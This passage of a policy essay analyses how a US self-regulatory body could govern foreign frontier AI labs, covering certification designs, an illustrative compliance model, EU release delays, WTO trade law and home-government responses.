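Congress could instead make foreign labs follow the SRO's rules without joining it, as Thomas proposes. The rules would apply once a lab made a frontier model available to American users. The lab would have to pass the tests, report serious incidents and perhaps pay a fee for each model. If it didn't, the supervising agency could fine it and ban the model from the American market. The agency should impose these penalties itself, because the foreign lab would not have signed an agreement to accept penalties from the SRO.

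Thomas defends this arrangement as normal. Foreign companies list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing, and Thomas says the same of SROs generally. FINRA is at least a partial exception, because its foreign-owned members vote like the rest. The PCAOB gives neither American nor foreign audit firms a vote. In Thomas's SRO, by contrast, American labs would help elect the people who write the rules for their foreign competitors.

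FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If American labs held all the industry seats on a similar board and voted as a bloc, they would need only two independent governors to win a vote. Under Thomas's proposal, governors with no business ties to the industry would hold the majority, and no rule would take effect until the supervising agency approved it. These protections should stop a rule that openly singled out foreign models. Such a rule might also break trade commitments.

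Independent governors would be less useful against a rule that was neutral on its face. Suppose the SRO required every lab to admit inspectors to its data centres at a day's notice. American labs could comply easily. A French lab might need its government's permission, and a Chinese lab would almost certainly not get it. The rule would have a real security purpose, so independent governors might vote for it in good faith. American labs would also have a commercial reason to propose it, and nobody involved would have a reason to suggest a version that foreign labs could meet.

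Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, made this complaint more bluntly in September, when he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He argued that the dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so it has an interest in the matter, but small American companies have a similar worry. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Thomas expects the SRO to enforce its rules partly because members will want to see their rivals examined. Foreign labs would be the easiest rivals to examine, because they couldn't vote to have the members examined in return.

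A vote wouldn't help foreign labs much. In an SRO of a dozen members, the American labs would outvote Mistral whenever they agreed with one another. Nguyen and colleagues suggest paying for the work of defining "safe" and "tested" entirely with money from outside the industry, and letting the labs fund only shared testing tools. That would probably protect Mistral better than a vote. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, goes further and argues that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. If a public agency wrote the standards and the SRO only ran the tests, foreign labs would have less to fear from their competitors. But the agency would need more technical staff, which the SRO's supporters hope to avoid.

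The main practical weakness is enforcement. Like the AI Office, the agency would send orders and fines to a lab that might have no staff or assets in the country.

### A certified host or a chaperone

Thomas's rule for closed foreign models puts the duty on an American company instead. Before offering a foreign model to customers in the United States, a host, reseller or deployer would have to get the SRO to certify the version it offered. If it didn't, the agency could fine it, and would have no difficulty collecting from Amazon or Microsoft.

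The rule would affect the foreign lab through its contract, much as Section 106 affects Chinese audit firms. Amazon would have to get evidence from Moonshot about how K3 was trained or stop offering the model.

Congress could require a foreign lab that sells directly to Americans to route its American business through a US company that belongs to the SRO, similar to the chaperone in Rule 15a-6. The chaperone could take payments, keep records of use, accept legal papers for the lab, and shut off American access if the SRO ordered it. A securities chaperone cannot shut off the foreign firm's product, so an AI chaperone could be a stronger safeguard.

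Hosts would have a conflict of interest. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest American clouds and also develop their own models, and under Thomas's rule they would decide whether a foreign competitor's model was worth certifying. Amazon already carries K3 beside its own models because customers want it, so the conflict may not matter for popular models. But a small lab in Seoul could find that no host would pay for its tests. The statute could let the lab apply for certification itself and make the result valid at every host. Thomas would have each deployer's version certified separately, which makes sense where hosts add their own safeguards but would repeat much of the work.

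Thomas would fund the SRO by charging companies that provide computing power, which would pass the charge on to their customers. Running a foreign lab's model on American machines would therefore help fund the SRO, even if the lab itself paid no dues. A lab that served Americans from data centres in Singapore would avoid the charge, which would make its price slightly lower and give it another reason to stay offshore.

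This design's main weakness is that host certification covers the companies an American agency can already reach, but leaves out a lab's own app and website unless the lab agrees to use a chaperone. Thomas concedes that even sophisticated blocking won't stop a determined user.

### Reciprocity

Under reciprocity, a foreign lab could offer its model in the United States once its home regulator had approved it. The home regulator would do the testing and impose any fines. If it did its job badly, the American side could stop recognising its approvals, for one model or for the whole country.

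At present there is very little for regulators to recognise in each other's AI oversight. Korea's law relies on companies' reports about their safety measures. The EU AI Act doesn't require the AI Office to approve a model before release, so the French developer Mistral has no certificate to present abroad. The United States has no certificate to offer in exchange, since its own review is voluntary. The SEC twice explored mutual recognition for brokers but never added it to Rule 15a-6, even though it already supervised brokers and could compare foreign rules with its own.

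The approach also raises political problems. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that Google's version could leave other countries adopting a standard that American companies helped write. An American regulator focused on hacking and weapons might ignore concerns elsewhere, such as models that work badly in local languages. Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

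The criticism of Google's text is fair, and a balanced agreement would only partly answer it. If the United States and the EU accepted each other's approvals on identical terms, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI could all enter Europe without further tests, while Mistral would be the main company to benefit in the other direction. But the AI Office, which has a small safety staff, would get results from tests it might not be able to run alone.

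A narrower agreement could cover only the tests for cyber and biological risks, which don't differ much between countries. Each side would keep its own rules on everything else, including copyright and privacy. Kenyan regulators, for example, would still be responsible for dealing with a model that failed in Swahili. Nguyen and colleagues also propose reserving seats in the American body for allied governments, so France would have a say in rules that bind Mistral, but Mistral would not have a vote.

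None of this would help with China, whose tests Congress would be unlikely to accept.

### Three labs under the four designs

Suppose three foreign labs each have a closed model above the threshold. A lab in Lyon sells to Americans through a subsidiary in Boston. A lab in Shenzhen sells subscriptions to Americans from servers in Singapore and has no American office. A lab in Busan has no American customers of its own, but licenses its model to one American cloud company, which runs it.

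| Design | Lyon lab, with a US subsidiary | Shenzhen lab, selling from abroad | Busan lab, on a US host only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | The subsidiary joins and the parent agrees to open its records. The SRO can collect fines in Boston. | The lab must join or stop selling. If it does neither, the SRO can't expel it because it never joined. | The lab must join only if the law treats licensing to a host as serving Americans. |
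| Rules without membership | The lab has the same duties but no vote. The agency can fine the subsidiary. | The lab has the same duties. The agency can ban the model but will struggle to collect a fine. | If the law covers licensing, the lab has the same duties, and a court could intercept its licence fees. |
| Certified host or chaperone | The subsidiary can act as chaperone and apply for certification. | The lab must hire an American chaperone, or its sales are illegal. | The host gets the model certified or drops it. |
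| Reciprocity | The lab could rely on the AI Office if the EU began approving models. | The lab has no realistic route, so another design has to apply. | The lab could rely on Korean approval if Korea began giving it. |

The Lyon lab is easy to regulate under any of these designs except reciprocity, which requires the EU to act first, because the lab has staff and money in Boston and presumably wants to keep them there. It would object to being regulated without a vote.

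Whether the Busan lab has duties of its own depends on how the law defines "serving Americans." If it means dealing with the end user, the cloud company serves them and the lab has no such duties. The EU avoids this result by treating the lab as the provider even when another company hosts its model. Congress could do the same, but host certification makes it less necessary, because the cloud company can't offer the model until the lab has supplied the evidence. However, the lab's only host might decide that a Korean model isn't worth the expense.

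The Shenzhen lab is the difficult case. A chaperone would give the SRO a company it could punish, and the lab might accept one to keep its subscribers. If the lab refuses, every design relies on a ban that someone other than the SRO has to carry out. Congress would need to give the agency the power to order payment firms to stop processing the subscriptions and app stores to remove the app. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act does not list such a power, and neither Hassabis nor Thomas proposes one.

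## Whether a foreign developer complies, withdraws or stays out

The Shenzhen lab could hire an American compliance monitor, keep selling illegally or give up its American customers. Congress can't choose for the lab, but it can change how much the lab gains or loses from each option.

### An illustrative model

This model illustrates the choice with invented numbers. R is the profit a lab could make in the market if it had no rules to meet. C is the cost of complying, including tests, staff and fees. D is the expected loss from disclosure, such as from a training method leaking after the lab shows it to an examiner. A lab that complies earns R − C − D.

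A lab that serves the market without complying can expect to earn S − pF. S is the profit it still makes when intermediaries such as hosts, app stores and payment firms refuse to deal with it. F is the fine, and p is the chance that the regulator imposes and collects it. A lab that leaves the market earns zero there.

Let R = 100, C = 10, D = 20 and F = 150. S is 80 if few intermediaries refuse, and 20 if the hosts refuse.

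| The lab's choice | Profit if p = 0.1 | Profit if p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 70 | 70 |
| Serve without complying, S = 80 | 65 | 77 |
| Serve without complying, S = 20 | 5 | 17 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

When few intermediaries refuse, the lab's choice depends on p, the chance that it pays the fine. It complies if p is 10% and evades the rules if p is 2%. The two options are equal at p = 1/15, or about 6.7%. For a company like Clearview, which keeps nothing in the countries that fine it, p is probably well below that.

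A regulator that can't raise p above 0.02 could raise the fine instead, but the fine would have to exceed 500, more than three times the original, before complying became more profitable. Reducing S is much easier. Complying is more profitable once S falls below 73, so it would be enough for intermediaries to cut the lab's illegal profit by a tenth. A ban can therefore work even though some customers will still reach the lab through a VPN, because the lab will comply if it loses enough of the others.

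This is the main argument for putting the duty on intermediaries, but a rule covering only cloud hosts leaves S close to 80 for a lab that sells mostly through its own website.

Pressure on intermediaries makes evasion less profitable but doesn't make compliance cheaper. Suppose D rises to 110 because the lab's own government would punish it for handing over its records. The lab would then lose 20 by complying, so it either leaves or keeps whatever illegal business it can. The regulator has reduced use of an unexamined model without learning anything about it.

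A small market has a similar problem. Much of C and D is fixed, since a lab needs about the same test results and documents for Denmark as for the whole EU. If R were 25 and the costs stayed at 30, complying would lose money. Developers may therefore not comply if a small country asks for as much as the EU does, which could be one reason Korea asks for less.

Labs can also launch late. Suppose complying on launch day would cost 60 instead of 30 because nobody yet knows what the rules require. The lab would earn 100 − 60 = 40. If it waits three months of the model's one-year life, it loses a quarter of R, but the regulator may have explained the rules by then. If so, complying would cost 30 and the lab would earn 75 − 30 = 45, so it would do better to wait.

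### The Brussels effect

A lab that complies in one market must decide whether to follow the same rules elsewhere. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that companies often do, and that the EU can therefore spread its rules around the world without treaties or other countries' cooperation. A company changes its product to keep its European customers, then finds it cheaper to sell the changed product everywhere.

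Bradford, a law professor, gives five conditions for this. The market must be too valuable to abandon, and the regulator must have the expertise and power to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than other countries', because a company that meets the strictest standard usually satisfies the rest. They must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers in Munich, rather than an investment fund's money, which can go to another financial centre. Finally, it must be impractical or too expensive for the company to keep a different standard for each market.

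Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They call the effect "de facto" when companies follow EU rules abroad without having to, and "de jure" when other governments adopt similar rules. In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU, then whether to offer one version of its product or two. Offering two is expensive if the EU's rules require a change early in development, because the company has to build and maintain both versions from that point. But offering one is expensive if customers elsewhere dislike the compliant product or won't pay more for it.

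They made several forecasts:

- Some high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, would probably meet EU standards outside Europe too.
- Foundation models (roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models) might do so, because developers would want their customers to be able to build compliant products.
- Much of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms, would have little effect abroad because companies could cheaply offer different versions.
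- Some developers might launch later in the EU or not at all, and smaller companies would find the rules hardest to bear.
- Other governments would copy parts of the AI Act. California was a plausible candidate, but the US federal government was much less likely to follow.

The forecast about high-risk systems is still untested because the EU postponed the rules. They will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those inside regulated products, according to *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, an article on a Korean news site (송, 2026). The article cites an estimate that compliance costs €29,300 a year per system, which a large company could easily afford but a start-up with several products might not.

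### Models that reached Europe late

The best evidence on delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation where Anderljung was head of policy in 2022. It covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

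The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The researchers relied on public sources, whose information about a delay often comes from the company, and the company may prefer to blame a law it dislikes. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers think American companies slow their launches to make a political point. The true number of regulatory delays could therefore be somewhat lower than 56.

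Most of the regulatory delays came from data protection law, particularly its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text models. The EU had more delays than the UK, although their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI suggests that EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. This is consistent with labs delaying launches because they expect the rules to become clearer.

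GovAI measured when models became available, not how many people or businesses used them, so its findings don't show that data rules are "stalling AI adoption", as *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) claims. Delays also became less common over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. The EU had to wait for the world's top-ranked model only once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the European web app 71 days late. Even then, European developers could use it through the API on the same day as Americans.

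GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but its data ended more than two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. According to Figueiredo (2026), GovAI's researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

### Meta, OpenAI and Apple

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release in the EU its multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. BTW Media's *Meta pauses EU AI model rollout amid regulatory concerns* attributes the decision to uncertainty over EU rules, especially data protection. Meta kept the restriction in April 2025, when its licence for the multimodal Llama 4 gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained the model.

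Meta also holds products back from parts of the United States. Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that when Meta planned to use facial recognition to verify users' identities, it left Texas and Illinois out of the tests, along with the EU and the UK. It was still talking to regulators in all four places.

OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU or the UK. In January, Fortune (2025) described Sora as the latest product held up by European regulation, alongside products from Google, Microsoft and others. OpenAI opened Sora to Europeans at the end of February, less than three months after the original launch.

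Apple's dispute has lasted longer. Apple withheld its first set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, from European iPhones in 2024 and released them there in the spring of 2025. On June 8, 2026, it announced that European iPhones and iPads would not get its new assistant, Siri AI, either. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no date for releasing it there.

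The DMA requires Apple to let rival assistants work with the iPhone on equal terms. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), Apple said that the Commission's reading of the law would give any assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and that the Commission had rejected a plan to open up gradually over 18 months. A Commission spokesman called the plan a request for an exemption and said that nothing in the DMA prevented Apple from launching. Both accounts can be correct, because the EU allows Apple to launch Siri AI, but only on a condition that Apple won't accept.

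Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Virkkunen discussed the dispute by video on June 30, but the launch was still blocked afterwards (Stanciuc 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In August, Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, pointed to a new Commission question-and-answer page that contradicted Apple's account. By October, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought a delay of about five months was the best case. He also saw the delay as a way for Apple to pressure the Commission (van Genabith 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*).

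If Gurman is right, Apple is withholding Siri AI from Europe to bargain for lower values of C and D, which the simple model treats as fixed. Apple can wait because most Europeans who want an iPhone will buy one without Siri AI. A lab that sells little except access to its models would lose nearly all its European income if it withheld them. Apple's example is therefore a poor guide to what Moonshot or Anthropic would do, though a lab could copy it on a smaller scale by withholding a single feature.

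### Regional versions and worldwide changes

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about the DMA fits this case well. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that Europeans will get Siri AI on Macs and its headset, but not on iPhones or iPads. Americans will get it on all of these devices, so the EU's demands haven't changed the product elsewhere.

Privacy rules have had more influence abroad. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers around the world still use the terminology of the EU's data protection law in their privacy policies. Privacy rules may also have influenced how ChatGPT works outside the EU. In April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The timing suggests that the Italian order contributed, but other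 customers had reasons to want such a setting too.

The same analysis of privacy policies found only "faint traces" of the AI Act. Only Mistral, a European developer, mentioned it explicitly. But the study appeared just three months after the duties for general-purpose models began, and a lab wouldn't normally describe its tests for biological risks in a privacy policy. The finding is some evidence that the Act had little early influence on privacy policies, but almost no evidence about whether it affected testing.

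A worldwide effect seems most likely for testing, because several duties under Articles 53 and 55 are hard to divide by region. A lab that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before its European launch has also tested the model it sells in the United States. It can't protect the weights from theft only for Europeans, and Americans can read the training summary once it is online. If a lab excludes data from training to respect European copyright notices, that data is missing from the model everywhere unless the lab trains a second one. In contrast, a lab can switch off image generation for European accounts without changing the model.

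It is harder to show that the EU caused labs to do any of this. In 2023, before the AI Act became law, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities, and they might have done similar tests without the Act. No lab is publicly known to have started a particular test or security measure to meet the Act and then applied it to models it didn't sell in Europe, which would be the clearest evidence.

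The forecast about other governments has been fairly accurate. Korea's local-agent rule resembles Article 54 of the AI Act. In September 2025, California passed a law that makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, while Congress has passed nothing comparable. But Siegmann and Anderljung warned that governments may adopt similar rules because they face the same problem, and it's difficult to tell whether they did so for that reason or copied the EU. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the AI Act, finds broad agreement on how to regulate frontier AI but continuing disputes over definitions and scope. A lab therefore can't assume that documents written to comply with the AI Act will also satisfy California law.

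### What Chinese labs earn abroad

The model depends most on R, but Chinese labs have no reliable public total for revenue in the United States or the EU. 卜 reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* that MiniMax, a listed Chinese developer whose models Amazon hosts, earned $70.8 million outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, or 60.8% of its revenue. The article gives no separate figures for the United States or the EU.

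Revenue also overstates what MiniMax has to lose. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, was only 17.9%. If foreign sales earned the same margin, they produced about $12.7 million in gross profit over the six months, before research costs. The American and European shares must be smaller. A requirement that cost a few million dollars a year would therefore matter to MiniMax but barely affect Google. The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size, €15 million, is about a fifth of MiniMax's 2025 revenue of $79 million, but it would affect the company's decision only if the Commission could collect it.

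These figures are already out of date. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年* (2026) reports that by August MiniMax's revenue had reached an annual rate of $800 million, or about $67 million a month, up from an average of $19 million in the first half of the year. If its foreign share of revenue and its gross margin stayed the same, MiniMax would make a gross profit of roughly $87 million a year abroad.

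Current profit may not be MiniMax's main concern, either. It made an adjusted loss of $293 million in the first half of 2026, mostly because of research spending, and is presumably counting on larger sales later. A lab in that position might comply to stay in the American market even if complying would cost more than it now earns there. It might also delay complying as long as it could, since the same fixed costs would be easier to bear after a year of growth.

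## Trade law and the response of home governments

A lab that dislikes a market-access condition can complain to its own government. That government can challenge the condition at the World Trade Organization (WTO), retaliate with tariffs, or forbid the lab to comply, as China did with its auditors.

### Duties under the services agreement

A lab that sells access to its model from abroad is exporting a service, so the main treaty that applies is the WTO's *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS). Some GATS duties bind every member in almost every sector. The most important is most-favoured-nation treatment, which requires a country to treat one member's services no worse than similar services from any other. If the United States admitted French models but excluded Chinese ones with the same test results, it would need an exception to justify the difference.

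Two other duties depend on each member's schedule, a list of the sectors it has agreed to open. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* describes the two main commitments in these schedules. Market access rules out quotas on the number of suppliers, limits on foreign ownership and a few similar restrictions, unless the schedule reserves them. National treatment requires a country to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own.

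Governments wrote most of their schedules of WTO services commitments in the 1990s, and none lists AI models. The United States listed computer services, including data processing, and set no limits on supplying them from abroad. A server in Singapore that answers an American's request to a model is arguably processing data. The United States could reply that a system able to write software is a new kind of service that nobody promised to open. But WTO judges have tended to read old commitments broadly. In 2009 they held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings covered music sold online.

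If the American commitment doesn't cover AI, Congress could reserve the whole market for American labs without breaching its market access or national treatment obligations, provided it shut out all foreign labs alike. If it does, the United States would have to justify any such restriction under the treaty's exceptions.

One exception covers measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. A government can invoke public order only against a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Other exceptions cover human health and the enforcement of laws on fraud, privacy and safety. None permits arbitrary discrimination between countries or a disguised restriction on trade.

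A separate exception lets a country protect its essential security interests in war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that only it can judge when its security is at stake. WTO panels interpreting the same words in the agreement on goods have disagreed with that position, and in 2022 they rejected this defence of American steel tariffs. A panel might also doubt that there was an emergency between the United States and China soon after a three-day summit between their presidents, such as the one in September 2026.

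### Antigua's case against the United States

The closest precedent for a ban on AI services from abroad concerns online gambling. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, licensed companies that took online bets from Americans. In March 2003 it began a WTO case against the American laws that prevented this trade. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, notes that the three federal laws at issue were older than both internet gambling and American membership of the WTO.

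The United States first argued that it had never made a commitment on gambling, including in *Appellant Submission of the United States of America*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which conducts American trade policy. The American schedule of commitments listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" but did not mention gambling. The panel that heard the case ruled against the United States in November 2004, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, did the same on April 7, 2005. The schedule had followed a standard WTO list of sectors, and the classification behind that list put gambling under the heading the United States had used.

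The Appellate Body reasoned that a complete ban on supplying a service online has the same effect as a quota of zero, so the American laws breached the market-access commitment even though they set no quota for foreign bookmakers. Irwin and Weiler (2008), in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services (DS 285)*, consider the decision important mostly because the Appellate Body applied the market-access article to what looked like internal regulation.

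The United States then relied on the exception for public morals and public order, citing organised crime and gambling by children. The panel accepted that the laws served these aims but not that they were necessary. According to Our World Is Not for Sale, a network critical of the WTO, the panel's reason was that the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to look for a less restrictive alternative together. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, reasoning that talks that might lead to nothing are not an alternative to a law, and accepted that the laws were necessary.

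The defence failed anyway, because another federal statute appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races across state lines. The United States could not show that its ban applied to those companies as it did to Antigua's, so it had not met the condition against arbitrary discrimination.

The United States did not change the horse-racing law, and a second panel found on March 30, 2007 that it had not complied. That May it announced that it would withdraw its commitment on gambling, and it later offered other members, including the EU, compensation in other sectors. Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States thought the figure should be $500,000. Arbitrators set the amount at $21 million on December 21, 2007, the date given in the Taiwan WTO & RTA Center's *United States — Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling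 and Betting Services*. They assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, which made their estimate of Antigua's loss much smaller.

Antigua buys too little from America for its tariffs to matter, so the arbitrators let it suspend its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. WTO members gave the final authorisation in 2013. Antigua talked of selling American films and music without paying their owners but did not do so. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the dispute as pending.

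### A ban on uncertified models

A foreign lab can enter the market if its model passes the SRO's tests, whereas Antigua's bookmakers had no way to satisfy American law from Antigua. A certification rule therefore looks more like ordinary regulation than a quota of zero. That argument weakens if the SRO refuses to test Chinese models or sets conditions that it knows they can't meet.

Congress couldn't avoid GATS by leaving the work to a private body, because GATS also covers the rules of non-governmental bodies that exercise powers delegated by a government. A country must also administer its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially in the sectors it has listed. The WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* describes a newer agreement in which some members promise to base authorisations on objective and transparent criteria. An SRO would have trouble looking impartial if American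 labs on its board voted on a French competitor's certificate, which is another argument for a majority of independent governors.

The horse-racing point is the most useful one for anyone drafting an American statute. Federal testing is still voluntary for American labs, so if Congress required certification only for foreign models, it would give domestic firms a much larger exemption than the one that lost the United States the gambling case. A later exemption for American start-ups could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. But the ruling on necessity would help the United States, because it suggests that Congress could require tests of French models without first trying to negotiate a recognition agreement with the EU.

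Losing a WTO dispute might do the United States little harm. It has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it. The EU, which conducts trade policy for France, might prefer to negotiate or threaten countermeasures of its own.

It would be awkward for China to bring a complaint at the WTO, because since August 2023 it has itself required security assessments and registration for many publicly available AI services, and its regulators can have non-compliant foreign services blocked. Those rules wouldn't defeat China's complaint, but they would expose China to a US case in return.

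### Compulsory membership in trade treaties

Trade negotiators have already dealt with private regulators that foreign firms must join, but only in finance. The WTO's *Understanding on Commitments in Financial Services* is an optional set of stricter promises, which the United States accepted. Under it, a country that requires foreign financial firms to have "membership or participation in, or access to" a self-regulatory body to compete on equal terms must ensure that the body gives national treatment to foreign firms resident in its territory.

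The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has a similar clause, which also covers firms that supply financial services from across the border and adds most-favoured-nation treatment. Such clauses are common in newer agreements. The financial chapter of Britain's agreement with India defines self-regulatory organisations to include any non-governmental body that exercises its own or delegated regulatory powers over financial firms.

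If the WTO clause applied to AI and Congress adopted Thomas's plan to bind foreign labs without giving them votes, the United States could argue that the clause doesn't help the Lyon lab because nobody has required its Boston subsidiary to join the SRO. But the clause also applies when access to the SRO is required, and a lab that can't sell without the SRO's certificate needs that access.

It is harder to say whether lacking a vote counts as worse treatment. Under WTO law, the test is the effect on conditions of competition, and a vote doesn't by itself help a lab sell subscriptions. France would answer that American labs could vote for rules that are harder for the Lyon lab to meet, such as inspections at a day's notice. France probably has the better argument, since the lab would lose its vote only because it was foreign. The Shenzhen lab, which sells from Singapore, would get nothing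 from the WTO clause because it isn't resident in the United States.

Both clauses cover only finance, so Mistral and Cohere can't use either. They would have to rely on the general national-treatment rule, which again raises the question of whether the American commitment on computer services includes AI.

Cohere, as a Canadian company, might get more protection from the USMCA's chapter on digital trade. The chapter forbids a government to demand a foreign company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling software. Regulators may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. A targeted inspection by the SRO would probably qualify, but a rule requiring every lab to hand over its code before each release might not. It isn't settled whether a model's weights count as source code.

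### American threats over EU digital rules

Governments often skip the WTO and retaliate directly. The main American tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices that it considers unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and then impose tariffs or other restrictions. The tariffs don't have to fall on the industry in the dispute, as the market-research firm TrendForce (2026) points out, so the United States can respond to a rule about app stores with tariffs on steel or wine.

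In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that taxed or fined American technology companies. The EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports that July, but insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. Trump threatened a Section 301 case in September after the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, but the fine stood. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened European service companies by name. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that Mistral and the software company SAP were among them, and that USTR said American law allowed "fees or restrictions on foreign services". The American government had thus raised the possibility of restricting Mistral's access to the United States for reasons unrelated to the safety of its models.

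The threats continued in 2026:

- In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.
- On July 21, Foo (2026), in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, reported that 25 members of Congress had asked for trade investigations.
- On July 23, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. The next day Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation. Three days later, by TrendForce's account, public information still amounted to a political announcement rather than a formal case.
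- In October, Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner in Brussels, quoted a POLITICO report that Washington would not lower its steel tariffs unless the EU enforced the DMA more gently.

By December 1, American duties on steel and aluminium had reached 50% and Trump was threatening new tariffs on EU goods, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026). It's unclear how much of this was about digital rules.

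The threats have not made the EU repeal its digital laws or stop fining American companies. They were mostly about the DMA and digital taxes, and the AI Office still sent its first requests for information a month after Trump's July announcement. It hasn't yet fined an American lab or ordered a model off the market, and either step would test the Commission's resolve much more. Canada, which depends far more on American trade, dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks.

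Section 301 works much like the threat to delist Chinese companies. Steelmakers and winemakers do not enforce the DMA, but they lose sales and can press Brussels to end the dispute. 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, quotes a Chinese trade consultant, 严光普, who thinks the most damaging feature of Section 301 is that it uses one industry to settle a dispute in another.

### Chinese limits on disclosure

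A home government can also make compliance illegal. China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. The maximum fine is 5 million yuan (about $700,000), and the authorities can close the business. The Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal data. The laws on state secrets and espionage are vaguer and carry prison sentences, so managers in China have personal reasons to ask permission before sending anything sensitive. China also requires licences to export certain technologies, which since 2020 have included some AI techniques.

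(China isn't alone in this. A French law of 1968 restricts giving commercial or technical documents to foreign authorities outside treaty channels, which could slow Mistral down too.)

An AI regulator could avoid part of the conflict by choosing carefully what to ask for. Suppose the SRO tests Kimi K3 on Amazon's servers in Virginia. Moonshot has already published the weights, so the test needs no data from China, and Moonshot could hardly claim they were secret. Requests for training records and unpublished test results are more likely to cause conflict, because Moonshot presumably keeps them in China. If Amazon asked for them under a contract, Moonshot could argue that Amazon isn't a law-enforcement body. But if Amazon had to pass them to an American regulator, Chinese officials would probably treat the request as the regulator's own.

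Beijing could approve disclosures case by case or sign an agreement, as it eventually did on audits. Washington showed little interest in a similar deal on AI in autumn 2026. On September 26, just after his summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report of September 29, says he again refused to work with Xi on governing AI. The two governments had agreed at the summit to set up a channel for AI safety warnings, but this falls far short of accepting each other's tests.

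The refusal matters even for an agreement that excludes China. GATS lets a country recognise licences from some members and not others, but it must give the rest an adequate chance to negotiate a similar arrangement or show that their own licences deserve recognition. If the United States recognised the EU's approvals but refused to discuss China's, China would have a reasonable complaint. However, the rule refers to the licensing of suppliers and may not apply to a certificate for a model.

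### Consumer protection or protectionism

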